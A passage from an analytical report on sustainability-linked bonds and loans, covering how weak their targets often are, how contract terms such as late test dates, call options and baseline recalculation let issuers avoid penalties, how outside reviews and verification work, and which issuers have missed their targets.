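| No emissions target | 320 | 42% |
| Target leaves out major sources of emissions | 200 | 26% |
| Target not disclosed | 84 | 11% |
| Target wholly or partly too weak for the sector's path | 39 | 5% |
| Target uses emissions per unit of revenue | 20 | 3% |
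| Passed | 105 | 14% |

Most of the bonds that failed in Climate Bonds Initiative's press release *86% of SLBs not aligned with climate best practice* (2024) did so because of what their targets covered, although the headline could be read to mean that most issuers had promised cuts that were too small. Only 144 bonds reached the comparison with a climate path, and 105 of those passed. A drug company that tied its bond to patients' access to medicines would fail at once, however demanding the target, and so would a power company that promised to build more wind farms instead of stating a cut in emissions.

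Leaving out major sources of emissions is a more serious failing. Seven of the ten largest issuers tied all or most of their bonds to targets that excluded scope 3 emissions, the largest source in their sectors. Similarly, the General Mills target leaves out 96% of the company's emissions.

The share of bonds that passed was rising and reached 33% by value in 2023, helped by large bonds from the government of Chile. The Climate Bonds Initiative partly credits better guidance, including its own method, released in July 2023. But the share would also have risen if issuers with weak targets had left the market.

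### Targets that issuers had already met

The reviewers also checked progress at the 50 largest issuers, excluding national governments. They assumed steady progress from each baseline to its target and compared that path with the latest results, usually from 2022. Issuers had already met all the targets on 12% of the sampled bonds, while every KPI was behind schedule on 31%. The bonds that were behind came from only 16% of issuers, because some, such as Enel, had sold many bonds with similar targets.

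Meeting a target early does not prove that it was easy, and almost all of these targets were due by 2025 anyway. The Italian gas network company Snam is a clearer case, because it had already met an emissions target due in 2030. According to the Climate Bonds Initiative, some issuers had met their targets before they sold the bond, so they would face the penalty only if they later stopped meeting them.

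Bonds that passed the climate test were behind schedule more often than those that failed it, and none of the bonds that had met all their targets passed. Few bonds in this sample passed, but the pattern makes sense because targets strict enough for a climate goal are usually harder to reach.

A bond can fail the climate test even if its target is hard to meet, as Enel's case shows. Almost all of Enel's bonds failed the test because their targets left out major emissions. GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* points out that the targets covered power and heat generation but not the company's gas supply business. Enel still missed the target.

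Estimates of progress depend heavily on who makes them. Feldhütter and colleagues cite a tracker from the bank NatWest that put 86% of selected European and American bonds on course at the end of 2022, a much more optimistic assessment than the Climate Bonds Initiative's for the same year. Neither figure is a forecast, because companies often cut emissions in jumps, when a new plant opens or an old one closes, and a company that is behind a steady path can still meet its target on time.

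### Do investors reward harder targets?

Aleszczyk and Loumioti (2024), as summarised by Berrada and colleagues, found that institutional investors do not distinguish between bonds with different degrees of sustainability impact, and generally overpay for bonds with unambitious goals. If so, issuers with easy targets borrow more cheaply in return for very little. They would have a reason to choose harder targets if investors paid less for bonds with easy ones.

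Feldhütter and colleagues report somewhat more encouraging evidence. They multiplied each bond's possible penalty by the estimated chance of a miss, and found that investors paid more for bonds where the product was larger. The result was statistically significant in only about half of their calculations, which is unsurprising given how rough the estimated chances are. The link suggests that investors take some account of difficulty when they value the possible extra interest. But this only shows that they expect to be paid if a company misses its target, not that they will pay extra for ambition itself.

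### How often should a company miss?

Defenders of these bonds say that critics expect too much. GlobalCapital argues that a sustainability-linked bond can cover the whole of an issuer's activity and is always tied to an improvement, but some bonds had targets that the issuer had already met before the sale. Thomä argues in *Jakob Thomä… in defence of sustainability-linked bonds* that a company that misses an ordinary sustainability target usually gets a little bad press, whereas one that misses a target in a bond pays more for its capital. This penalty is an advantage over a bare promise, but it matters little when the company is unlikely to miss the target.

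A better defence is that companies choose their targets years in advance and control only part of the result. In the General Mills calculation, the random shocks over five years had a standard deviation twice as large as the cut the company promised. Enel attributed much of its shortfall to geopolitical events, including the war in Ukraine. A sensible finance director will leave some margin for such events, so a target the company will probably meet is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

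Given the same uncertainty, a large market with no misses would almost certainly have very easy targets. If ten companies each had a 39% chance of missing, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that all ten would succeed would be less than 1%. With a 14% chance each, it would still be only 22%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how hard a target should be for effort to increase the chance of success the most. The table below again uses General Mills's emissions history and treats "effort" as doubling the past rate of improvement.

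| Cut required by 2025 | Chance of missing without effort | Chance of missing with effort | Difference effort makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (the actual target) | 31% | 7% | 24 points |
| 43% (the past trend) | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
| 65% | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 87% | 84% | 50% | 34 points |

Effort matters most when the target is halfway between where the company is already heading and where it could get by trying. A company that tries will still miss such a target about three times in ten. The exact rate depends on a very short and erratic history, but the pattern holds for any company in this model.

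The penalty is worth $5.8 million in present value, so General Mills could sensibly spend up to about $1.4 million on the effort at the actual target and $2.2 million at the 65% target, with no change to the coupon. But the company would have little reason to volunteer for the harder target. Even after making the effort, it would expect to pay about $1.8 million in penalties instead of $0.4 million, so it would want investors to accept a lower starting coupon.

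## How can a borrower miss the target and still avoid the penalty?

How much a borrower pays for missing a target also depends on when the target is tested and whether the borrower can repay the debt before then. Other clauses let the borrower recalculate its results or renegotiate the target. It can use any of these options without breaching the contract.

Suppose a company sells a $500 million ten-year bond with the usual 25 bp step-up, so that each year at the higher rate costs it $1.25 million. Suppose also that investors accept a yield 9 bp lower because of the label, as Kölbel and Lambillon estimated. That saves the company $450,000 a year, or $4.5 million over ten years. If the company misses its target, the result depends on the other terms:

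| Terms | Extra interest after a miss | Saving from the label | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rate runs for seven years | $8.75 million | $4.5 million | Company loses $4.25 million |
| Higher rate runs for two years | $2.5 million | $4.5 million | Company gains $2 million |
| Company repays at face value after three years, before the higher rate starts | Nothing | $1.35 million | Company gains $1.35 million |

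The 9 bp saving is doubtful. If the saving were the 1.2 bp that Feldhütter and colleagues estimated, it would total only $0.6 million over ten years. The company would then lose $1.9 million in the second case, and would come out slightly ahead only if it repaid early.

### Late observation dates

General Mills's test came 36% of the way through its bond's life, while Holcim's comes about 90% of the way through.

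Ul Haq and Doumbia measured lateness in the same way, as the time from sale to target date divided by the bond's life. They studied 208 of the 228 sustainability-linked bonds sold by the end of 2021, leaving out 20 that lacked data. These 208 bonds had 322 penalties and rewards. For coupon step-ups, the average target date fell 57% of the way through the bond's life. Step-downs lower the coupon if the company meets its target, which gives the company a reason to want an early test. Their average target date fell 36% of the way through.

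One would expect this pattern if issuers chose dates to suit themselves, but the sample had only 19 step-downs to compare with 229 step-ups. The gap also shrank from 21 percentage points to 13 once Ul Haq and Doumbia allowed for differences between bonds and between issuers, which left them with 80 observations.

They also found that an extra 25 bp of step-up went with a target date about 11 percentage points later in the bond's life. On a $500 million ten-year bond tested at the average date, a 25 bp step-up would cost $5.35 million in total. If the company doubled the step-up and moved the test 11 points later, the total would be $7.95 million, so the later date would cancel about half of the increase. The correlation could mean that companies offer an impressive step-up and then take part of it back by setting a later date, or that companies with distant targets raise the step-up so that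 the few remaining payments add up to a meaningful penalty.

Companies with higher carbon dioxide emissions chose later dates too, but the effect was small and would matter only for the very largest emitters. An extra 10 million tonnes a year went with a delay of 0.5% to 1.3% of the bond's life, or roughly three to seven weeks on a ten-year bond.

A late test can be reasonable, because companies often announce climate goals for round years such as 2030 and replacing a power station takes a long time. A bond could have earlier tests, and some set interim targets, but missing an interim target has no financial effect, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Sustainability-Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets* (2023).

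### Early repayment

A call option lets the issuer repay a bond before it matures, from a stated date and at a stated price. Once the issuer has repaid the bond, it owes no more coupons at either the original or the penalty rate.

Ul Haq and Doumbia found call options in 65% of the sustainability-linked bonds, compared with 23% of corporate green bonds and 12% of conventional ones. These figures overstate the problem, because most of the options are useless for avoiding a penalty. Some allow repayment only in the last three months. Others are "make-whole" options, which require the company to pay bondholders the present value of all the coupons they would lose. After excluding both kinds, Ul Haq and Doumbia were left with 40 bonds, or 19% of the sample.

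The 12% figure for conventional bonds comes from a single 2021 working paper and looks low. Call options are common in conventional corporate bonds, especially those of speculative-grade companies, which rating agencies consider more likely to default. These companies want to be able to refinance at a lower rate if their credit improves, so a call option doesn't prove that the issuer planned to avoid a penalty.

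Credit quality explains much of the pattern in this sample. Almost half of all speculative-grade bonds had a useful call option, against 11% of investment-grade bonds, and speculative-grade issuers sold 75% of the bonds that had one. Bonds whose only penalty was a step-up made up 74% of the whole sample and had 74% of the useful call options, which is what chance alone would produce. Ul Haq and Doumbia found a link between step-ups and call options only in calculations that included the issuer's characteristics and covered 106 bonds or fewer. They found no consistent link between call options and the size of the penalty.

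The timing of the options is more suspicious. Among step-up bonds with a useful call option, about half were already callable by the target date, about a third became callable in the following six months, and only 17.5% became callable later. In most cases, a company that missed its target could repay the bond after at most six months of higher interest.

A company that calls a bond to escape a step-up still has to find the money to repay it. If General Mills had missed its target and had to borrow at 5% to repay its 2.25% bond, it would have paid an extra $13.75 million a year to avoid a penalty of $1.25 million. Calling the bond makes sense mainly for a company that could refinance at close to its old rate. Ul Haq and Doumbia could not examine how often this happens because the market was too young. Latham & Watkins says investors generally disapprove of it.

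### A call price that includes the step-up

Some bonds cost the issuer more to repay early if it has not met its targets. The Mexican petrochemical company Braskem Idesa sold one that adds about 0.2% to the call price in that case. A bond from Constellium, which makes aluminium products, has no such increase.

Fewer than half of the step-up bonds with useful call options had such a charge, and only 7.5% applied it to a call before the target date. The one-time charge averaged 15.4 bp, while the step-up averaged 31.2 bp a year. On a $500 million bond, the company could pay $770,000 to avoid $1.56 million a year in extra interest.

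A larger charge for early repayment closes the gap. In the example above, a company that repays after three years avoids seven years of step-ups, which add up to 1.75% of the bond's face value. If the contract sets the call price at $101.75 per $100 of face value instead of $100, the company pays bondholders the same $8.75 million it would have paid in step-ups by keeping the bond. A fairer charge would be about $7.8 million, the value of those step-ups discounted at 3% a year, because the bondholders receive the money sooner.

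A make-whole formula does the same if it uses the higher coupon. *Capital Markets Insights* (2023) cites a 2021 survey by Covenant Review, a firm that analyses bond contracts, in which 6 of 14 sustainability-linked bonds left unclear whether the formula used the higher coupon.

If a company calls the bond, repaying it early, before the test, nobody knows whether it would have met the target. *Capital Markets Insights* describes a growing consensus that the contract should either forbid such a call or set the price as though the company had missed. The second rule makes a company that would have met the target pay more, but it can avoid this by waiting for the test and then repaying at the lower price. The bond market's trade body now recommends more strongly that the test or penalty date come before any call date, according to Linklaters' *ICMA updates to the Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles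 Q&A*.

In 2021, some bonds already prevented companies from avoiding the penalty by repaying early. Instead of a higher coupon, these bonds had a lump-sum penalty due at repayment. In every such bond in the World Bank sample, a company that repaid early without having met its targets owed the full amount.

### Recalculating the baseline

When a company buys or sells businesses, its original target may no longer make much sense. Many bonds therefore have a recalculation policy, which allows or requires the issuer to change the KPI or target after certain events.

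Imagine a company that emitted 1 million tonnes in its baseline year and still does. Its bond requires a 20% cut.

| Event | Baseline (tonnes) | Target (tonnes) | Emissions after the event (tonnes) | Cut still needed (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Buys a plant that has always emitted 300,000; corrects the baseline | 1,300,000 | 1,040,000 | 1,300,000 | 260,000 |
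| Buys a plant whose emissions have already fallen from 300,000 to 200,000; corrects the baseline | 1,300,000 | 1,040,000 | 1,200,000 | 160,000 |
| Sells a plant emitting 200,000; corrects the baseline | 800,000 | 640,000 | 800,000 | 160,000 |
| Sells the same plant; leaves the baseline alone | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |

A correction is legitimate after the first purchase because it keeps the required emissions cut at 20%. Without it, the company would have to cut the enlarged business's emissions by 38% merely because of the purchase.

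After the second purchase, the same correction makes the target easier to reach, because the company gets credit for the one-third cut in emissions that the plant's previous owner had already made. In the last row, the company reaches its target on the day it sells the plant, although the plant keeps emitting under its new owner. A company that could choose when to recalculate would do so after buying a plant but not after selling one. A sound clause would therefore require recalculation after both purchases and sales, and have an outside reviewer confirm the figures. Under the bond market's guidance, according to Linklaters, a company may reach its target through acquisitions and sales but should tell investors how these affect the bond's ambition.

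A company should also adjust its baseline when it changes how it calculates emissions. For example, if better data lower its estimate of the emissions from each unit of electricity, it should apply the new estimate to both the baseline and the latest year. Otherwise, the new estimate alone will make its reported emissions fall.

Even an honest restatement of the baseline can turn a narrow miss into a pass. When General Mills raised its 2020 baseline, the emissions allowed under a 21% cut rose from 590,000 tonnes to 626,000. The change made no difference to General Mills, which was far below both figures.

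### Carve-outs for changes in law

General Mills also reserved the right to leave certain changes in the law out of its calculation. According to Slaughter and May, the American trade association's model wording for loans has a related clause that lets either the borrower or the lenders ask to renegotiate after certain events, including changes in law.

Without an applicable exclusion, a company pays for bad luck as well as for lack of effort. Enel blamed much of its shortfall on events such as the war in Ukraine, and the step-up still applied. Latham & Watkins report that some issuers were affected when governments turned to domestic coal as a temporary replacement for Russian gas after the invasion. A power company that misses its target because government policy made it burn more coal has not missed it for lack of effort. But excusing the company shifts the risk of bad luck to its investors,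 and a loosely worded clause might also excuse a miss caused by rules that everyone expected when the company sold the bond.

A new law can also make a target too easy. If the government orders every utility to close its coal plants, a utility may meet a once-difficult target just by complying with the law. The LMA's *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) says that targets should go beyond the legal requirements "applicable from time to time", which implies that a stricter law should lead to a stricter target. A clause that only lets the borrower off does not make the target stricter.

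### Who can agree to an easier target?

A borrower that cannot avoid a miss through recalculation may ask for a new target. A loan's "rendez-vous" clause sets out when it can do so, and some versions are very broad. The Chancery Lane Project's *Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2024), a set of model clauses from a group of lawyers who draft climate terms for contracts, allows talks of up to 60 days if either side determines that the targets "are no longer fit for purpose". A borrower could make that claim about a target that had only become difficult to meet.

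The LMA's template is narrower. Its August 2026 revision has two standard triggers, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sustainability-linked loans provisions updated by the LMA*. One is a merger, purchase or sale likely to have a material effect on a KPI or target. The other is notice of a change to the KPI, its method, the baseline or the target that is likely to have such an effect. The parties can add other triggers.

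The 2023 version of the template did not specify how many lenders must agree to a new target. Slaughter and May found that several recent loans required only a majority, which in English-law loans usually means lenders who together account for more than two-thirds of the loan. A bank that thinks the new target is too easy can then be outvoted, whereas it could veto the target if the contract required unanimity.

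Lenders can use the clause too, for instance to ask for a harder target after the borrower has comfortably beaten the old one. Slaughter and May's *2025 updates to the Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* notes that some clauses let the parties reopen a loan when the market's principles change or when lenders think the loan no longer complies with them.

A bond is harder to renegotiate than a loan, because the company must hold a formal vote of its bondholders unless the recalculation policy already allows the change. Latham & Watkins mention this exception as an advantage for issuers, and it is also why investors should read the policy closely before they buy.

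As of May 2023, the firm had not seen an issuer ask bondholders to relax a sustainability target, but it described how one might. A utility that had planned to replace gas plants with cleaner ones but spent the money on securing gas supplies could ask for a later deadline.

Documented resets of loan targets are also hard to find, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, because loan agreements are private. Slaughter and May say that borrowers are unlikely to have to disclose even that they have signed a sustainability-linked loan. A company and its banks could agree on an easier target without anyone else knowing.

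### Loans signed before anyone has chosen a KPI

If a loan is signed before its targets are set, the borrower has no target to miss. Grosvenor Group, a British property company, signed a sustainability-linked credit facility worth the equivalent of £1.1 billion without a complete set of KPIs, according to GlobalCapital's *Grosvenor signs ‘sustainability-linked loan’ with no KPIs in place*. GlobalCapital's *Banks draw ire as sustainability-linked loan given with zero KPIs* reports that the borrower of a facility of the same size, evidently the same one, had 12 months to add them.

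GlobalCapital's editorial *You snooze but you don't lose* defends these sleeping loans and compares signing one to setting an alarm clock. It argues that a company may have to refinance before its sustainability plans are ready, and that without this option it might take an ordinary loan and never return to the subject.

Under the LMA's 2025 guidance, a borrower whose loan does not yet have targets should explain the delay and show lenders its existing sustainability strategy. The guidance also recommends that every lender approve the first targets, if practicable. But the borrower has little incentive to agree on targets, because the margin does not change until it does. If the parties never agree, the borrower keeps an ordinary loan at the ordinary margin.

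A lawyer at Pinsent Masons warns that a company could still publicize a loan as sustainable before agreeing on the terms that would make it so. The guidance forbids this, and under the August 2026 template a loan can lose its label if the parties don't agree on KPIs and targets by a final deadline.

In another version, the loan has targets for its first years but not for later ones. The guidance lets this loan carry the label from the start. If the parties never set the later targets, the loan should lose the label.

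### Losing the label

Lenders call the removal of a loan's label "declassification". Under the LMA's 2023 template, the borrower may then no longer describe the loan as sustainability-linked, and the margin stops changing with the borrower's results.

The second effect can help a borrower that misses its target. In the earlier example of a $1 billion loan, a borrower paying 1.55% after a miss would go back to 1.50% and save $500,000 a year. Slaughter and May report that some lenders have proposed repeated misses as a reason for removing the label, which would end the penalty for the borrowers that miss their targets most often.

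Some lenders try to prevent this by asking for the highest margin to apply after the loan loses its sustainability label. Borrowers reply that a loan without the label should have no sustainability terms, and in 2023 that was the more common arrangement. Under a compromise in the American model wording, a borrower whose renegotiation fails pays an agreed increase for a fixed number of days, after which the adjustment lapses.

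Under the LMA template, a borrower cannot remove the sustainability-linked label on its own. If it refuses to agree to new targets after a merger, for example, the lenders vote on whether to declassify the loan. They may hesitate to do so because a bank with a sustainable lending goal might no longer be able to count the loan towards it.

A borrower can't easily avoid the penalty by refusing to report either, because failing to report typically raises the margin. The August 2026 template also lets lenders vote to remove the label if the borrower repeatedly fails to deliver the compliance certificate, or if other breaches last for a "prolonged period", a term the parties must define.

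Losing the label could embarrass a company that had advertised the loan. The 2023 template treats the loss as permanent but does not require the borrower to announce it. If the company keeps calling the loan sustainability-linked, it risks a default, even though missing the target would never have caused one.

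## Who checks the targets and the results?

A borrower proposes its own targets and calculates its own results, so the market's principles call for two outside checks. Before the sale, a reviewer assesses the targets and terms in a second-party opinion. Afterwards, a verifier checks the reported figures, usually once a year.

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), the bond market's trade body, publishes the rules for bonds. Under its *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024), an issuer should get an opinion on its targets and must have its results verified. The same applies to loans under the Loan Market Association (LMA) principles.

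| | Second-party opinion | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the sale or signing | Yearly for bonds; for loans, whenever the result could change the terms |
| Reviewer | Usually a sustainability research or rating firm | Usually an auditor or environmental consultant |
| Who pays | The borrower | The borrower |
| Subject | Choice of KPI, ambition of the target, baseline, plan for reaching it | The KPI figure and whether it meets the target |
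| Publication | Normal for bonds, optional for loans | Expected for bonds; loan borrowers may show it to lenders only |

A verifier confirms that emissions fell by 21% without judging whether that target was ambitious enough. A company with a trivial target and accurate figures can therefore pass verification every year, and the second-party opinion is the only check on the target itself.

Many sustainability-linked loans are made without an outside opinion on their targets. Slaughter and May report that borrowers don't typically seek one when they take their KPIs and targets from an existing sustainability strategy. Banks usually know a borrower better than bond investors do, and they can renegotiate a loan more easily if the targets prove unsuitable.

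### What a second-party opinion examines

The reviewer first considers whether the KPI matters to the company's business and whether the company can measure it consistently. It then compares the target with up to three benchmarks: the company's own record, its peers, and a scientific path or official goal. ICMA recommends that the company's record cover at least three years.

ISS ESG wrote the opinion on the General Mills bond, whose target was a 21% cut in scope 1 and 2 emissions over five years. The company's figures show how much a reviewer's assessment depends on which comparison it emphasises.

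- **Own record:** emissions fell by 7.7% a year between 2018 and 2020, while the target required only 4.6% a year. But emissions rose between 2019 and 2020, so a reviewer who started from 2019 would find the target much more impressive.
- **Peers:** the answer depends on which food companies the reviewer chooses and whether their targets cover the same emissions.
- **Science:** a 21% cut over five years is 4.2 percentage points a year. That is exactly the minimum pace that the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate climate targets, has required for scope 1 and 2 targets consistent with 1.5°C of warming.

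A reviewer could truthfully call this target consistent with climate science even though it required slower progress than the company had recently made. The KPI also left room for judgement, because it was easy to measure but excluded most of the company's emissions.

Not every KPI can be compared with a scientific benchmark. ISS ESG's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds and Loans* suggests using sector or national goals where no international target exists. The firm has also reviewed the drug companies Teva and Sanofi's targets on access to medicines, an area with no equivalent of a carbon budget.

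Reviewers can give an opinion on a bond without assessing the size of its penalty. ICMA's *Guidelines for Green, Social, Sustainability and Sustainability-Linked Bonds External Reviews* (2022) allow for reviewers who lack the financial expertise to judge whether a step-up is meaningful, and recommend that they say so in the opinion. A bond could therefore receive a favourable opinion even if nobody independent had assessed its penalty.

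### What an auditor does

Verification usually provides either limited or reasonable assurance. These are auditors' terms for two levels of confidence, which differ mainly in how much evidence the auditor gathers.

A company with 40 factories might report emissions of 580,000 tonnes, just under its target of 590,000. If nobody entered the gas burned on a production line that one factory opened during the year, and that gas caused another 15,000 tonnes of emissions, the company emitted 595,000 tonnes and missed its target.

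For limited assurance, the auditor would typically interview the staff who compile the total, recalculate some of the figures and compare each factory's emissions with the previous year's. The factory's reported emissions look normal because its old production lines burned about as much gas as before. The auditor concludes that nothing has come to its attention to suggest the total is materially wrong.

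For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also test how the company collects its data, visit some factories and trace a sample of entries back to meters and gas bills. If the sample included this factory, the auditor would probably find the missing gas. The conclusion is also stronger, because the auditor states positively that the figure is correct in all material respects.

The definition of a "material" error matters when the result is close to the target. The missing 15,000 tonnes are 2.6% of the reported total. An auditor who treated errors below 5% as immaterial could find the omission and still approve the figure, even though correcting it would trigger the penalty. A contract can avoid this by requiring a lower materiality threshold when the result is near the target.

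Borrowers mostly choose limited assurance, according to Slaughter and May. Reasonable assurance costs more and takes longer, and it may not suit some KPIs, especially those unrelated to climate. Under the LMA principles, a borrower need not pay for a second check of figures already verified for its annual report. But the auditor may have planned that work around the whole report rather than the one figure that determines an interest rate.

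### Who is responsible if a review is wrong?

The verifier works for the borrower, and lenders normally have no contract with it. Slaughter and May say verifiers don't usually address their reports to lenders or let lenders rely on them. Doing so would make it easier for lenders to hold a verifier liable for mistakes. Auditors also tend to avoid the word "verify" and offer only "assurance".

Loan contracts instead make the borrower responsible. Under the LMA's 2023 template, two directors sign the compliance certificate, and the borrower promises that its sustainability information is accurate in all material respects. If the borrower discovers an error in the certificate, it must send a corrected one and pay any extra interest it owes. The error is not itself a default.

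For bonds, ICMA's principles disclaim any liability and state that the banks selling a bond aren't responsible if the issuer breaks its commitments. The 2022 guidelines call for reviewers to carry professional liability insurance only "if applicable". The market's own rules give investors no claim over a misleading statement, though national securities law may.

### The borrower pays the reviewer

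A reviewer known for rejecting weak targets may lose business to a more lenient one. Daniel Cash, who studies the credit rating industry at Aston University, describes this "ratings shopping" in Eco-Business' *‘Second-party opinions’*. The article lists Sustainalytics, S&P Global Ratings, ISS-Corporate and Moody's as the four main providers.

Sustainalytics' *Sustainability-Linked Financial Instruments and the Role of the Second-Party Opinion* suggests that a company might seek better terms on its debt if an opinion confirms that the deal fits the principles. This is a reasonable way for a reviewer to appeal to issuers, but it means the company is paying for a favourable opinion.

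Mitchell, Sigurjonsson and colleagues interviewed six European review providers for *Information Asymmetries in the Green and Sustainable Bond Market* (2025). They found that the providers' main challenges included aligning the goals of issuer and reviewer and getting the information they needed. Information was hard to get partly because departments within the issuer did not all have the same information.

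Under ICMA's guidelines, reviewers should publish a statement on conflicts of interest and be independent of whoever advised the company on its targets. If one firm does both jobs, it should at least keep the two teams apart. ICMA's *External Reviews* page lists 50 firms that say they follow the guidelines, with a note that ICMA has not checked whether they do.

The usual defence is that reviewers depend on their reputation, because an opinion is useless to an issuer once investors stop trusting the firm that wrote it. Some evidence suggests that investors value these opinions. Eco-Business cites a study of almost 1,300 corporate green bonds, which found that among issuers whose bonds had no credit rating, those with an opinion had lower borrowing costs.

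But reputation works only if people can see the mistakes. A credit rating agency's error is obvious when a company it rated highly soon goes bankrupt. If a reviewer approves a target that is too easy, however, the company meets it and the opinion looks sound. A missed target doesn't discredit the reviewer either, since it may show that the target was hard. Sustainable Fitch, another provider, told Eco-Business that an opinion is an evaluation at one point in time and that a miss would not necessarily require withdrawing it.

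Factual errors are easier to expose, though the consequences can be mild. In 2021, Vigeo Eiris reviewed a sustainability-linked bond from Adani Electricity Mumbai, an Indian power company, and stated that the company had no involvement in coal or other fossil fuels. After the bond was priced, the reviewer corrected the statement, blamed an "administrative error" and kept its verdict on the bond.

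### How often are opinions negative?

No one appears to have counted the negative opinions on sustainability-linked debt. A former ratings analyst told Eco-Business that it is "challenging" to find an opinion that criticises a KPI outright. The scale in ISS-Corporate's *Green, Social and Sustainability Bonds & Loans Methodology* includes "not aligned", so negative grades are at least possible in the wider market.

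Even a count would be weak evidence of how strict reviewers are, because companies need not publish opinions they dislike. Sustainalytics' *Green Bond Second-Party Opinions* describes a private assessment that issuers can later extend into a full opinion. A company whose private assessment is unfavourable can improve its plans, abandon the label or try another reviewer. If it improved its plans, the review process would have worked, but outsiders would see only the favourable opinion at the end.

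Even if every reviewer is honest, the public record can be flattering, because a company can approach several reviewers and publish only a favourable opinion. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of rejecting a certain weak target, independently of the others. A company that can approach three reviewers has a 78% chance of getting at least one favourable opinion. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* raises the same concern about credit ratings, which issuers also pay for and can disclose selectively.

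A favourable opinion is consistent with the Climate Bonds Initiative's finding that only 14% of bonds fit the Paris Agreement, because the reviewer checks whether a bond fits ICMA's principles, which do not require a climate target. In a panel discussion published by IFR (2021), a reviewer that had worked in the market since 2008 described its opinions as "a first-level check". Such an opinion does not prove to investors that a bond is ambitious.

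### What 50 large issuers reported

Once a company has sold a bond, investors need its yearly KPI results to tell whether it is likely to pay the step-up. The Climate Bonds Initiative found that 48 of the 50 large issuers in its sample published theirs. The Chinese utility State Grid kept its reports behind a paywall, and the French frozen-food company Picard gave them only to investors.

The quality of the reporting was less impressive than the amount. Most issuers explained why their results had changed, but they often didn't say how much each factor contributed. Without that, an outsider can't tell whether emissions fell because the company replaced its boilers or because it sold a factory. Snam did better by publishing both its actual results and figures adjusted for outside events.

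Restatements were a more serious problem. Several issuers revised old emissions figures but did not explain how this affected the targets on bonds they had already sold. A couple appeared to have changed their figures without mentioning it in their company reports.

The reviewers suggest that issuers state the old and new numbers for each bond. In their example, a company sells part of its business and lowers its baseline from 8,000 to 7,000 tonnes and its target from 4,000 to 3,300. The required cut rises from 50% to 53%, so anyone can see that the target has not become easier. ICMA encourages but does not require issuers to have an outside reviewer assess such changes.

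Some companies, including the Italian utility A2A and the Brazilian petrochemical company Braskem, also gave different targets in their bond documents than in their other reports. These mismatches generally looked like mistakes, since they brought the issuers no apparent benefit. For some other bonds, the reviewers could not calculate progress, most often because the issuer had not disclosed a baseline.

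By the end of 2022, the 50 companies had issued 28% of these bonds but raised 53% of the money. Large issuers usually have more staff to produce reports and more investors asking for them, so other issuers may well report less.

### Why loans are harder to check

The Climate Bonds Initiative left loans out of its review because borrowers disclose too little about them. That excludes a large market, which Eco-Business' *New ICMA guidance aims to bring integrity to opaque sustainability-linked loan market* puts at $1.5 trillion. Auzepy and colleagues also found too little disclosure, even for loans to listed companies.

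ICMA expects bond issuers to put their KPIs and targets in the bond documents and to publish the verification. The LMA also encourages borrowers to report publicly, but lets them share the information privately with lenders if they think that is appropriate. An outsider may therefore know that a company has a sustainability-linked loan without knowing what the company promised, how much missing a target would cost it, or whether it has already missed one.

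The Japanese bank MUFG arranged sustainability-linked loans for Royal Golden Eagle, a Singapore-based palm oil and paper company. The loans' KPIs included buying only from suppliers that met the company's deforestation rules by 2025. The campaign group RAN used satellite images to argue that deforestation had occurred in the company's concessions. Royal Golden Eagle replied that its creditors had approved the KPIs based on a second-party opinion from the consultancy ERM. When Eco-Business asked ERM how it had checked the company, ERM declined to comment, citing a confidentiality agreement with its client.

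Lenders can see more. Under the LMA's 2023 template, they can ask for any information they reasonably need to decide whether the borrower met a target, and the borrower must tell them if its verifier resigns or threatens to. But lenders have mixed motives for using these powers. They earn more interest if they find that the borrower missed a target, but a bank with a sustainable lending goal wants the loan to keep its sustainability-linked label.

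The Climate Bonds Initiative suggests that approved verifiers, such as audit firms, could read the confidential terms and tag the loans that meet standards similar to those for good bonds. The borrower could keep its targets, margin and even its name private. Outsiders would learn that a loan had passed, but they would have to trust the verifier's judgment.

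## How often have targets been missed and penalties paid?

Early penalties were rare partly because few sustainability-linked bonds had reached their target deadlines before 2025. This qualifies Franklin's report of near-uniform adherence, which fits a common belief that borrowers rarely have to pay. Issuers had sold more than 700 of these bonds by early 2024, but the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute (AFII), a think tank that follows this market, counted only about 24 with a deadline in 2024 and more than 250 with one in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025).

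The rate of missed targets also depends on whether one counts bonds or companies. S&P Global's *Higher costs loom for sustainability-linked bond issuers as deadlines approach* (2023) cites research by the bank Barclays, which found that only 15 of the bonds that qualify for bond indices had a test in 2023. Enel expected nine of its bonds to face a test that year, and it missed the target. If Barclays included all nine, more than half of the tests ended in a penalty, but Enel was one of at most seven issuers.

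### The known cases

This table lists eight issuers that missed a target and one that met it.

| Issuer | Target | Result | Penalty | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Power Corporation (Greek utility) | Cut scope 1 emissions by 40% from 2019 to 2022 | 36% | 50 bp on €775 million | €4 million a year |
| Enel (Italian utility) | Emit less than 148 g of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt hour in 2023 | 160 g | 25 bp on €10.2 billion | €25 million a year |
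| L&Q (British housing association) | Cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by 20% from 2020 | Missed | 12.5 bp on £300 million | £375,000 a year |
| A2A (Italian utility) | 3 GW of renewable capacity | 2.6 GW | 25 bp on one bond | – |
| Axpo (Swiss power producer) | Add 1,500 MW of renewable capacity by September 2024 and 2,300 MW by September 2025 | Missed both | 15, 20 and 34 bp on three bonds | About CHF3.84 million (estimate) |
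| Accor (French hotel group) | Cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by 15%, and scope 3 by 15%, from 2019 to 2025 | Missed both | 12.5 bp per target on €700 million | €1.75 million a year |
| Air France-KLM (airline group) | Cut jet fuel emissions per tonne-kilometre by 10% from 2019 to 2025 | Missed | 37.5 bp on €500 million; lump sum on another €500 million | €7.5 million in all |
| Repsol (Spanish energy company) | Cut carbon intensity by 12% by 2025 | 11% or 16.3%, depending on the method | 25 bp on €650 million | €1.6 million a year |
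| Tesco (British supermarket chain) | At least 60% on its greenhouse gas measure | 68% | None on €750 million | None |

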